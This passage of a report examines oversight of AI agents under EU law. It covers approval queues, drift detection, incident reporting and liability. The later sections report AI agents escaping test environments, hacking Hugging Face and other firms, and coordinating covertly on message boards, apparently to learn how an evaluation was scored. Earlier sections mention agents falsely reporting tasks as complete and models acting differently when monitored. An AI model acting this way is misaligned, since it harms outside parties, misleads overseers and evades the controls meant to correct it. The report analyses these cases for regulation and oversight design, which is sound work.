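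They also argue that a provider can't ensure oversight by instructing the model to respect it. A language model's training text contains many examples of people and organisations evading supervision, and later training may have rewarded the model for getting past a human or automated grader. The limits therefore have to be enforced outside the model. If the refund agent requests 201 euros, the payment system should reject the request whatever the prompt said. The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the agent, because researchers cited by Nannini and colleagues found deployed agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report.

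### Approval, live supervision and later review

| Method | What the person does | Where it fits | Main cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval beforehand | Releases or rejects an action that the software has held | Actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment to a new bank account | Staff time for every held action, and delay | People may approve out of habit |
| Live supervision | Watches the agent work and interrupts it | Rare, risky tasks, such as changes to a live database | Somebody's full attention | The agent may act faster than the person can |
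| Later review | Checks a sample and corrects the errors | Actions that are cheap to reverse, such as refusing a refund | Staff time for the sample only | The harm has already happened |

Cost matters as well as reversibility. If a clerk costs 30 euros an hour, a three-minute check costs 1.50 euros. If 1% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the clerk catches every error, checking a 39-euro refund beforehand saves 39 cents on average, less than the check costs. Checking pays for itself only above 150 euros, so the retailer's 200-euro limit is a little high but not absurd. The calculation leaves out customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, because the retailer doesn't bear their loss. The retailer should sample refusals separately.

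*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends mixing these methods according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, since nobody can approve every step in a long chain. It also recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible as long as the agent stays the same, but if the vendor replaces the model in June, the good record from January to May is evidence about a different agent.

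Nannini and colleagues want the software to choose the method for each action. A rule that holds every payment treats a small, routine payment like a large, suspicious-looking one. They also propose holding only the steps that depend on the pending decision. If the agent is about to refund 300 euros, email the customer a confirmation and report the damaged parcel to the carrier, the report can go out while the refund and the email wait for a clerk.

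The Spanish data protection authority has adopted a simpler test, which Nannini and colleagues call the "rule of 2". An agent without human oversight shouldn't combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to take actions that affect people. The refund agent arguably combines all three, because it reads emails from strangers, looks up order histories and pays out money. The retailer could at least send a case to a clerk whenever an email asks for payment to a new account, which would have stopped the misdirected kettle refund.

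### The reviewers' workload

If the software holds 5% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly cases, clerks have to check 1,000. At three minutes each, that takes 50 hours a month, or about a third of one full-time job. If it holds 30%, they have to check 6,000, which takes 300 hours, or nearly two full-time jobs.

A small change in the settings could move the retailer from one figure to the other. Suppose the software holds every case in which the model's confidence falls below a threshold. An updated model may generally report lower confidence, making the queue grow sixfold overnight. A manager who budgeted for 50 hours then has to find more staff, hold fewer cases or let clerks work faster. Reviewing 6,000 cases in 50 hours leaves 30 seconds per case, barely enough to open the customer's photograph.

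### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) studied automation bias by having volunteers monitor a simulated flight. Those with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag and followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed such research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and concluded that experts make these errors too, and that training and instructions don't prevent them. This is a problem for Article 14, which relies partly on overseers remaining aware of automation bias.

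Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the scans contained one, but 30% when only one scan in a hundred did. A clerk checking refunds when 1% are wrong is in a similar position, and a better agent makes the clerk's task harder because it makes fewer errors.

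These experiments used flight simulators and luggage, not refunds, so the percentages may not carry over. There seem to be few experiments on approval fatigue, in which people approve an agent's requests with less and less thought over weeks. The retailer can measure the effect itself by adding known errors to the approval queue, much as airports test screeners with images of fake weapons. If clerks catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the retailer can estimate that the approval step catches roughly 60% of similar errors.

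The design of the screen can help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, such as asking them to decide for themselves first. They report that people followed wrong advice less often but liked these designs least. The retailer's clerks could record their own verdict before seeing the agent's, though that would probably take longer than three minutes.

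Fink's legal commentary on Article 14 warns, according to Nannini and colleagues, that the overseer can become a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures she could not realistically have prevented. A company that relies heavily on her may also invest less in other safeguards. Fink is arguing from incentives rather than counting cases, but the description fits the clerk with 30 seconds per refund well. Her name on the approval makes it look as if a person considered the case. The retailer can reduce the risk by giving clerks enough time and evidence, and by not counting rejected refunds against their productivity targets.

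### Stop controls

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index at the end of 2025. They found no documented stop option for four products that run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Users had little or no way to intervene while Perplexity's Comet or the agent from Browser Use was running.

On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all its agents at once or withdraw the deployment. If the retailer noticed a fault in the ranking agent on such a platform, it might have to shut down the refund agent too, and about 670 refund cases would pile up each day. An employee who knows this will hesitate to stop the agents.

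Approval controls also varied. Three developer tools asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents asked only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five products had a "watch mode" for following critical actions live.

Even without a documented stop button, the retailer can revoke the agent's access to the payment system. This stops payments but may leave cases half finished, for example with a confirmation email sent but no refund paid. Before launch, the retailer should interrupt test cases at each step and check what state they are left in. Article 14 would require a safe halt for the ranking agent, so its provider needs to run the same kind of test.

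### Several agents and one reviewer

On 24 November 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) opened the ballot on ISO/IEC 42105, a draft international standard on human oversight of AI systems. The draft offers organisations of all kinds guidance on human control and monitoring of these systems, but sets no requirements. It is unclear whether a final version had appeared by December 2026. CEN's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* proposes a separate European standard on human oversight that would include requirements. Nannini and colleagues had expected the first part of the same series to cover human oversight.

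According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42105 doesn't cover oversight of a group of cooperating agents as a whole. It therefore better suits a single system that presents one result to one reviewer, such as an agent that proposes a refund to a clerk. Suppose instead that one agent reads the complaint, another judges the photograph and a third proposes the payment. The clerk sees "refund 39 euros, damage confirmed" and has no reason to doubt the photograph. If each agent is right 98% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the group is right only about 94% of the time. A reviewer who checks each agent separately would find that each works well and could miss the group's higher error rate.

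*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes how an update can cause the same problem. In its fictional hospital, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds after surgery. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it, because it receives scores unlike those its maker tested it on.

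Somebody therefore has to oversee the connections between agents. The Singapore Consensus gives that job to whoever operates the software that coordinates them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists what this requires, including monitoring, points at which a person can intervene and reliable identities for the agents. At the retailer, a clerk could look at the photograph whenever the second agent's verdict decides the case. Choosing where people should intervene is still guesswork. Nannini and colleagues say that nobody has published validated measures of how well people oversee several agents at once, so a standard requiring "effective" oversight of a group would have no agreed test for it.

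### Foreseen behaviour, continued learning and drift

An agent's behaviour varies all the time, and most of this variation is harmless. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases based on what the provider assessed before release.

The ranking agent's model and design stay the same when it chooses between documented tools, adapts to a recruiter's instructions during a session or looks up a stored job description. This behaviour is part of the system the provider assessed, as long as the provider foresaw, tested and documented it.

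A system with continued learning updates its model's weights using data from its own work. For example, it might retrain every month on the applicants whom recruiters invited. Under Article 43(4) of the Act, such changes are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in its first assessment. Learning that the provider didn't foresee may be one.

Drift is harder to deal with because nobody decides on it. An agent with fixed weights can still drift if it stores notes between sessions. Suppose the ranking agent saves a note each time a recruiter rejects its first choice. After 500 notes, it may rank applicants with career breaks lower, although no recruiter asked for that. An agent may also start combining its tools in ways that its provider never tested.

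A model update that the vendor doesn't announce looks like drift to the retailer, because the agent behaved differently in June than in May and the retailer's own settings are unchanged. It is not drift in this sense, though, because a company decided to make the update.

### When a change calls for a new assessment

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change that affects compliance or the intended purpose is a substantial modification only if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment. The refund agent has no such assessment, so the definition matters only for the ranking agent.

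EU product law has an older test in the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding manual that national authorities rely on heavily. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *The 2022 Blue Guide* describes the test for products that undergo important changes, and Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) notes that the guide now has a three-point version for software. As Nannini and colleagues set it out, a software change creates a new product only if all of the following are true:

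- The change alters the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment didn't anticipate this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased.
- A company makes the changed product available or puts it into service.

Applied to the ranking agent, the two tests give roughly these results:

| Change | Article 3(23) | Blue Guide test |
| --- | --- | --- |
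| The vendor replaces the language model with a newer version | Substantial if the assessment didn't plan for it and it affects compliance, for example on accuracy | A new product if performance changes unexpectedly and the risk rises |
| The retailer adds a web search tool for looking up applicants | Probably substantial if the assessment covered only CVs | Probably a new product, since the function is new and so are the risks to privacy and fairness |
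| The agent accumulates notes on recruiters' choices | Unclear, because the provider may have foreseen the memory but not its effect | Unclear, because nobody has released anything new |

Some new tools matter less. For example, a calendar connection that books interviews after a recruiter has chosen the applicants would probably not change the agent's purpose or risk.

Memory fits the Blue Guide test worst. The test was designed for firmware updates and patches, which a company releases on a particular day. The ranking agent's memory grows a little with each application, and no single remark is an obvious modification. Nannini and colleagues consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current EU rules.

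Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for screening job applicants. Using it to assess existing staff for promotion, with attendance data and video analysis added, would probably be a substantial modification. The smaller changes he describes are harder to judge. The personnel department might extend the system from entry-level jobs to all jobs, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or use the vendor's own settings page to lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets an interview without changing any code.

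Schnurr observes that a provider has a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment, because all of these changes are judged against it. A provider that assesses its agent for every type of job, several model versions and a range of cut-offs pays more at the start but can make those changes later without a new assessment. A narrower assessment saves money but makes the provider's customers more likely to trigger a new one. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a research centre that received input from members including Apple and Microsoft, but his examples don't obviously favour providers. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and providers most need it to settle these cut-off and retraining cases.

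### How many cases it takes to see a change

Suppose 1% of the refunds that the agent handles are wrongful, and after a model update the rate rises to 1.5%. At 20,000 cases a month, that means 100 extra wrongful refunds. The retailer can discover this by having clerks check a random sample before and after the update. For a comparison of two rates, statisticians commonly estimate the sample needed in each period with this formula:

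n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate, 0.01, and p₂ is the new one, 0.015. The value z₁ is 1.96 if the retailer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The value z₂ is 0.84 if the retailer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.005² ≈ 7,700

The clerks would have to check about 7,700 cases from before the update and as many from after it. At 1,000 a month, the second sample alone takes nearly eight months, during which the agent makes almost 800 extra wrongful refunds. At 6,000 a month, it takes about six weeks. Even with samples this large, the retailer has a one-in-five chance of missing the rise.

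The real task is harder. The cases that clerks check for approval can't replace a random sample, because the software chose them for being unusual. If clerks overlook 30% of the errors, as the luggage searchers did, they would record a rise in the error rate from 0.7% to 1.05%, and the sample needed would grow to about 11,100. A retailer that repeats the test every month for a year has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent.

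Large changes show up much sooner. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 760 checked cases per period, less than a month's work at 1,000 a month. The retailer can also monitor measures that software can count without a clerk, such as the share of claims the agent approves or the number of tool calls per case. About two weeks of full data would be enough to detect a rise in the approval share from 60% to 62%. The retailer wouldn't know from this whether the agent had become too generous or customers had started sending better photographs, but the clerks would know what to investigate.

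If the vendor announces an update in advance, the retailer can run old cases through both versions in a test environment. Clerks then need to check only the cases where the versions disagree, since the others don't affect the difference between the two versions' error rates. This is one of the best reasons for the contract to require advance notice. Notice doesn't help with drift, because nobody can announce drift in advance.

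### What NIST found missing

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), found that no standard monitoring method had won general trust. The report draws on three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants described a lack of standards to monitor against, and some were unsure what to measure.

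Several of the gaps apply to the refund agent. Companies often have no baseline for normal performance and no agreed threshold for acting on a deviation. The correct answers needed to judge an agent's work are often late, costly or unavailable. A customer may take three weeks to complain about a wrongly refused refund, and many never will. For the ranking agent, the correct answer may not exist, because nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

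Rao and colleagues also report that people struggle to keep up with checks when a company rolls a system out quickly, and that logs from separate systems are hard to combine. Some of the literature they reviewed warns that a model may act differently when it is aware of being monitored, which would make a good result in a visible test less reassuring. Participants also complained of weak incentives. Monitoring costs money, and a company that finds a problem then has to deal with it.

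The report records what experts find difficult. Its researchers didn't test monitoring tools or measure how many companies have each problem. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, so some of the tools have probably improved since. The lack of correct answers is less likely to have been resolved, because better software doesn't make customers complain sooner.

### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

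Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift can't comply with the Act. They argue that a conformity assessment covers an agent that behaves within certain bounds. If the agent may leave those bounds without the provider noticing, the provider can't show that oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring still meet the requirements, so it can't lawfully put the agent on the market once those requirements apply.

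The argument is too strong if "untraceable" includes every change that the provider might miss. All monitoring misses small changes for a while, as the refund figures show. Ordinary scoring software has the same weakness when the mix of applicants changes, and the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not a constant one. An authority could reasonably accept a provider that would notice a tripling of errors within a month but not a rise of half a percentage point.

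It also matters whether the provider can't detect the change or just can't explain it. If the provider sees in the results that the ranking agent has started to put older applicants last, the provider can suspend the agent without knowing the cause, which looks compatible with Article 14. A provider that would never detect the change is in a much worse position, and Nannini and colleagues are probably right about such an agent. No court or authority has yet ruled on the point.

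As a remedy, they propose that the provider regularly save a version of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare the agent's behaviour with the original assessment, set thresholds that trigger a review, and record how it decides whether a change is substantial. Suppose the rankings in June differ from those in March. The provider restores the March version and runs the same 500 applications through both versions. It then gives the June version the March memory. If the old rankings return, the stored notes caused the change. If they don't, the provider tries the March tools and then the March model. It has to run each application several times because the model's answers vary.

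This makes many changes traceable, but it has limits. The provider can't restore the March model if the developer has retired it. Web pages that the agent read in March may have changed, so the provider needs saved copies. The provider also can't test every sequence of tool calls in advance, since an agent with ten tools and six steps has a million of them. The saved memory contains applicants' personal data, which the provider can't keep indefinitely just because it might want to replay a ranking.

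Nannini and colleagues acknowledge that most current agents lack the monitoring tools this requires. In recruitment, a provider can avoid much of the problem by building a less adaptable agent. The provider can switch off the agent's memory between applicants, fix the set of tools it can use, and test each new model version before adopting it. A recruiter who dislikes two-page CVs would then have to tell the agent so for every applicant.

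## Reporting incidents and answering regulators

Monitoring will eventually find a mistake too large for the retailer to correct quietly. In this fictional case, a manufacturer recalls one kettle model, and a manager tells the refund agent to repay the 300 customers who bought it. The agent instead repays all 3,000 customers who bought any kettle, at 39 euros each, so 105,300 euros goes to people who weren't owed a refund. It also attaches a list of the 3,000 buyers, with their addresses and order histories, to 400 of the confirmation emails. At 16:20 on Tuesday, a customer forwards the list to a clerk and asks why she received it.

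### The first day

1. The retailer contains the damage. It revokes the agent's access to email and the payment system, asks its bank to stop any refunds still in the queue, and asks the 400 recipients to delete the list.
2. It preserves the records before anyone repairs the fault. It copies the action log, the emails, and the agent's settings and memory. It also asks the vendor in writing to keep its own records and to pass the request on to the model developer.
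3. It decides whether it must report the event and writes down its reasons, even if the answer is no. The note should include the time at which the retailer learned of the event, because most deadlines run from then.
4. It notifies whoever the law requires, with the facts it has so far, and sends the rest later.

Engineers will want to repair the agent immediately after an incident, which can destroy evidence. The law firm Jones Walker advises companies to develop investigation procedures that preserve it. For high-risk systems, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

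Waiting for a complete explanation is also a mistake. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and then used a general public inbox. The company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The GDPR and Article 73 both allow an incomplete first report.

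### Who has to tell whom

Most reporting duties cover only certain companies. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers financial firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover frontier developers, which train the most powerful models.

| Law | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Current force |
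| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system: a serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted critical infrastructure | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | From December 2027 for Annex III uses |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a model with systemic risk: a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
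| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | Controller: a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours; affected people without undue delay if the risk to them is high | Data protection authority; affected people | In force since 2018 |
| NIS2 | Organisation in a listed sector: a significant incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, then a final report within a month | National cybersecurity team or authority | In force through national laws |
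| DORA | Financial firm: a major IT incident | 4 hours after classifying it as major and at most 24 hours after discovery, with later updates | Financial supervisor | In force since January 2025 |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer: a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for imminent risks | In force since January 2026 |
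| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer: a safety incident | 72 hours | New York state | From January 2027 |

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

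Model developers can also sign a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. According to Hennis, the code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines of two to 15 days. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the GDPR's deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

### What the mass refund triggers

Only the GDPR clearly requires the retailer to report. The agent sent 3,000 people's details to 400 strangers, which is a personal data breach, so the retailer has until 16:20 on Friday to notify the data protection authority. Whether it must also tell the 3,000 customers depends on the risk to them. A list of kettle buyers is fairly harmless, but an order history may include a pregnancy test, so it would be prudent to tell the customers.

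The other duties in the table probably don't apply:

- Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the refund agent isn't one.
- Article 55 would require the model developer to report a serious incident. A data leak could arguably infringe obligations that protect fundamental rights, but the developer may never hear of it.
- NIS2 generally doesn't cover a shop that sells kettles. It may cover the vendor as a cloud provider, if the event counts as significant for the vendor.
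- DORA covers the retailer's bank, whose systems correctly paid what the retailer's agent requested.
- SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks from frontier models.

The vendor might have a further duty if it sells software that customers install. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Nobody attacked the refund agent, so this duty probably doesn't apply either.

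The retailer's report to the data protection authority therefore concerns the attachment. If the agent had paid out the same 105,300 euros without attaching the list, no law in the table would clearly have required anyone to report the payments. The same would be true if the agent had wrongly refused 2,700 valid claims, although the customers would then have borne the loss.

Reporting duties will apply to the ranking agent from December 2027. If it systematically ranked applicants over 50 last, it would probably infringe anti-discrimination law and cause a serious incident. The retailer would have to inform the vendor immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority. The vendor's 15-day reporting deadline can run from the moment the retailer becomes aware of the incident, so a retailer that spends ten days on an internal inquiry may leave the vendor with five.

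The Commission tried to limit duplicate reports. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems generally need to report only fundamental rights violations if they already have equivalent duties under laws such as NIS2 or DORA. The law firm A&O Shearman gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers a form for Article 73 reports, but the August 2026 start date it gives is out of date. Model developers have had a separate form for Article 55 since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert.

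### Events that nobody has to report

Suppose the refund agent requests 2,000 euros for a kettle and the payment system blocks it. The retailer learns something important about the agent, and other customers of the same platform might too, but no law in the table requires a report. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses. The Code of Practice mentions them three times, but only as a reason for a developer to reassess its own risks.

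Small harms also go unreported, even when there are many. If the agent wrongly refuses 200 customers a month at 39 euros each, they lose 93,600 euros a year in total. None of the 2,400 refusals is a serious harm to property, and the Act doesn't specify whether to count them together. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's form for model developers lets them group similar incidents in one report. Grouping saves paperwork for incidents that are already serious, but it presumably doesn't make 2,400 small ones reportable.

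Other failures arise from the interaction between two companies' agents. A carrier's claims agent might use "damaged" for any parcel with a dented box, while a retailer's agent treats the word as meaning that the product inside is broken. Hundreds of wrong refunds could follow, and both vendors could show that their agents worked as documented. Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes the provider of a system responsible for reporting its incidents, so neither vendor has a clear duty to report a mismatch between two systems.

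It is also unclear what companies must report when an agent causes harm during testing or internal use. Until 2026 this problem seemed rather theoretical.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI publicly confirmed the break-in later that month and also told the EU's AI Office. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In a later technical report, OpenAI found that a research model used only inside the company had "the broadest confirmed role" (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

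The main outside inquiry is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, examined events between 26 June and 13 July, and published their findings on 26 August. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

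Wijk and colleagues' access changed the public account of the incident. In July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) had described the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers. An engineer would need to know this to prevent a repeat, and outsiders could not have learned it from Hugging Face's side of the incident.

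The inquiry was limited by OpenAI's right to redact the report, although the investigators state that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days was also a short time. METR has called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause, and it acknowledges, according to The Decoder, that a full investigation could take weeks or months. No law seems to have required OpenAI to let these investigators in, so a company with more to hide could have refused.

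Other incidents became public more slowly. A Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI's agents had also used several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September after a Reuters report. By then, its officials had known for weeks.

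OpenAI filed a serious incident report on the wiki, although nobody was hurt and Hennis doubts that the Act required one. It filed no formal report on an earlier incident, in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a library of code for programmers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Act required a report on the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. If OpenAI can be unsure which events to report, an agent vendor with ten employees is unlikely to do better.

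### Whether the AI Act covers testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the agents, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the interview, also quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that the Commission won't enforce the Act in the testing phase but can once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties to manage systemic risk cover a model's whole life, from the start of its large pre-training run.

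The Commission's position seems reasonable as policy, because Hugging Face suffered the same harm whether or not OpenAI had released the models. The wording of the Act supports it less. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market". Whether the Act applies may depend largely on the model. Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, took part. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, an exemption for testing before release would be hard to apply to it. The internal research model is harder to bring under the Act, although Andrš argues that models never released to the public may still fall under it.

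The other point is whether the break-in was a "serious incident". Fischer and Presta consider this unclear, because it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property and disrupted no critical infrastructure. Commission guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. No court has ruled on either point.

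No US federal statute clearly requires companies to report breakouts by AI agents. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, will shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition.

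### Questions from regulators

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions under Article 55. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

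In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission was asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission had announced no finding against either company.

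Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a regulator's request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation is "finable on its own". Fines for developers can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. The retailer would deal with a data protection authority instead, but it should be just as careful. If it doesn't yet know who opened the attachment, it should say so in writing and give a date for the next update.

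In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office made its own enquiries and issued a call for evidence in October 2026. Data protection law applies to personal data in a test as well as in a finished product, so the regulator doesn't have to establish whether a model was on the market. But most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data, according to Fischer and Presta. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites Axios. Bot Mutiny also lists a legal non-profit's lawsuit against OpenAI over the break-in. California filed a separate suit on 16 November, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

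Regulators have few people for this work. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began, according to Stan. If a thorough investigation took four people three months, the unit could finish 36 a year, with no time for other work. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the AI Act for the European Parliament, told Soares that the Office needs more resources and technical expertise. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

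The Office has opened some channels that don't depend on developers. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The refund agent's vendor could use that channel if it suspected a fault in the underlying model.

### How much reporting to require

The case for a wider reporting duty is that developers currently choose much of what the public learns. The EU's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission, has raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny. Regulators can't tell from the known cases whether breakouts are becoming more common or companies are just disclosing more of them.

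A duty to report every error would fail, though. The refund agent makes 200 errors a month if 1% of its cases go wrong. If 10,000 companies ran similar agents, regulators would receive 2 million reports a month and would struggle to find the serious ones. Companies might also monitor less, because they would only have to report the errors they noticed.

Confidentiality matters too, because a leaked report on an attack could help other attackers. Companies also fear that a report will become evidence against them. The Code of Practice states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure their lawyers, but it doesn't stop a court from considering the facts in the report.

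Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses and their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot files a report within ten days, but this doesn't apply to accidents or crimes. Pilots trust the system partly because NASA is independent of the regulator.

A similar division could work for agents. Lawmakers could require a prompt report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outside system, in testing or in use, even if no one has yet proved serious harm. That trigger is narrow enough for a small team to handle and would have covered the Hugging Face case. For small harms, large deployers could publish a yearly count of wrong refusals and how many they corrected. Near misses suit protected voluntary reports, ideally to a body that can't fine the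 sender.

Careful companies will send more voluntary reports than careless ones, and may look worse as a result. Pilots have a personal reason to report, since it can save them from a penalty. A retailer whose payment system blocked a 2,000-euro refund faces no penalty, so it would gain little from reporting the near miss unless it received other companies' reports in return.

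## Establishing who pays for harm

After the mass refund, the data protection authority could fine the retailer for the leaked customer list, but the fine would go to the state. To get compensation, a customer needs a legal right to it and has to prove her own loss. Article 82 of the GDPR gives her that right for both financial and non-material damage. The AI Act has no equivalent, so if an agent that breached the Act ranked an applicant last, she would have to base her claim on another law, such as anti-discrimination law.

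A breach of a regulatory duty can help a claimant, because a court may treat it as evidence of carelessness. But a company that follows every rule can still owe compensation.

### What a claimant has to prove

The details vary between countries, but a claimant usually has four routes.

| Route | What the claimant must prove | Where an AI agent makes this hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | A promise, a breach and a loss, often without proving fault | People outside the contract usually can't sue on it |
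| Negligence | A duty of care, careless conduct and a foreseeable loss that it caused | Several companies contributed, and nobody may have predicted the step |
| Product liability | A defect, a type of damage that the law covers, and a link between them | Many losses that agents cause are purely financial |
| Agency law | That one person authorised another to act, or appeared to | Software isn't a legal person |

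In law, an "agent" is a person or company that can act for another, so an AI agent doesn't qualify. As Solicitors Journal explains, liability has to fall on a person or company behind the software. Courts generally treat the software as that party's tool. This approach worked in *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 Singapore case in which trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That is hard to do when an AI agent sends a refund to the account named in the latest email, because nobody wrote a rule telling it to do so.

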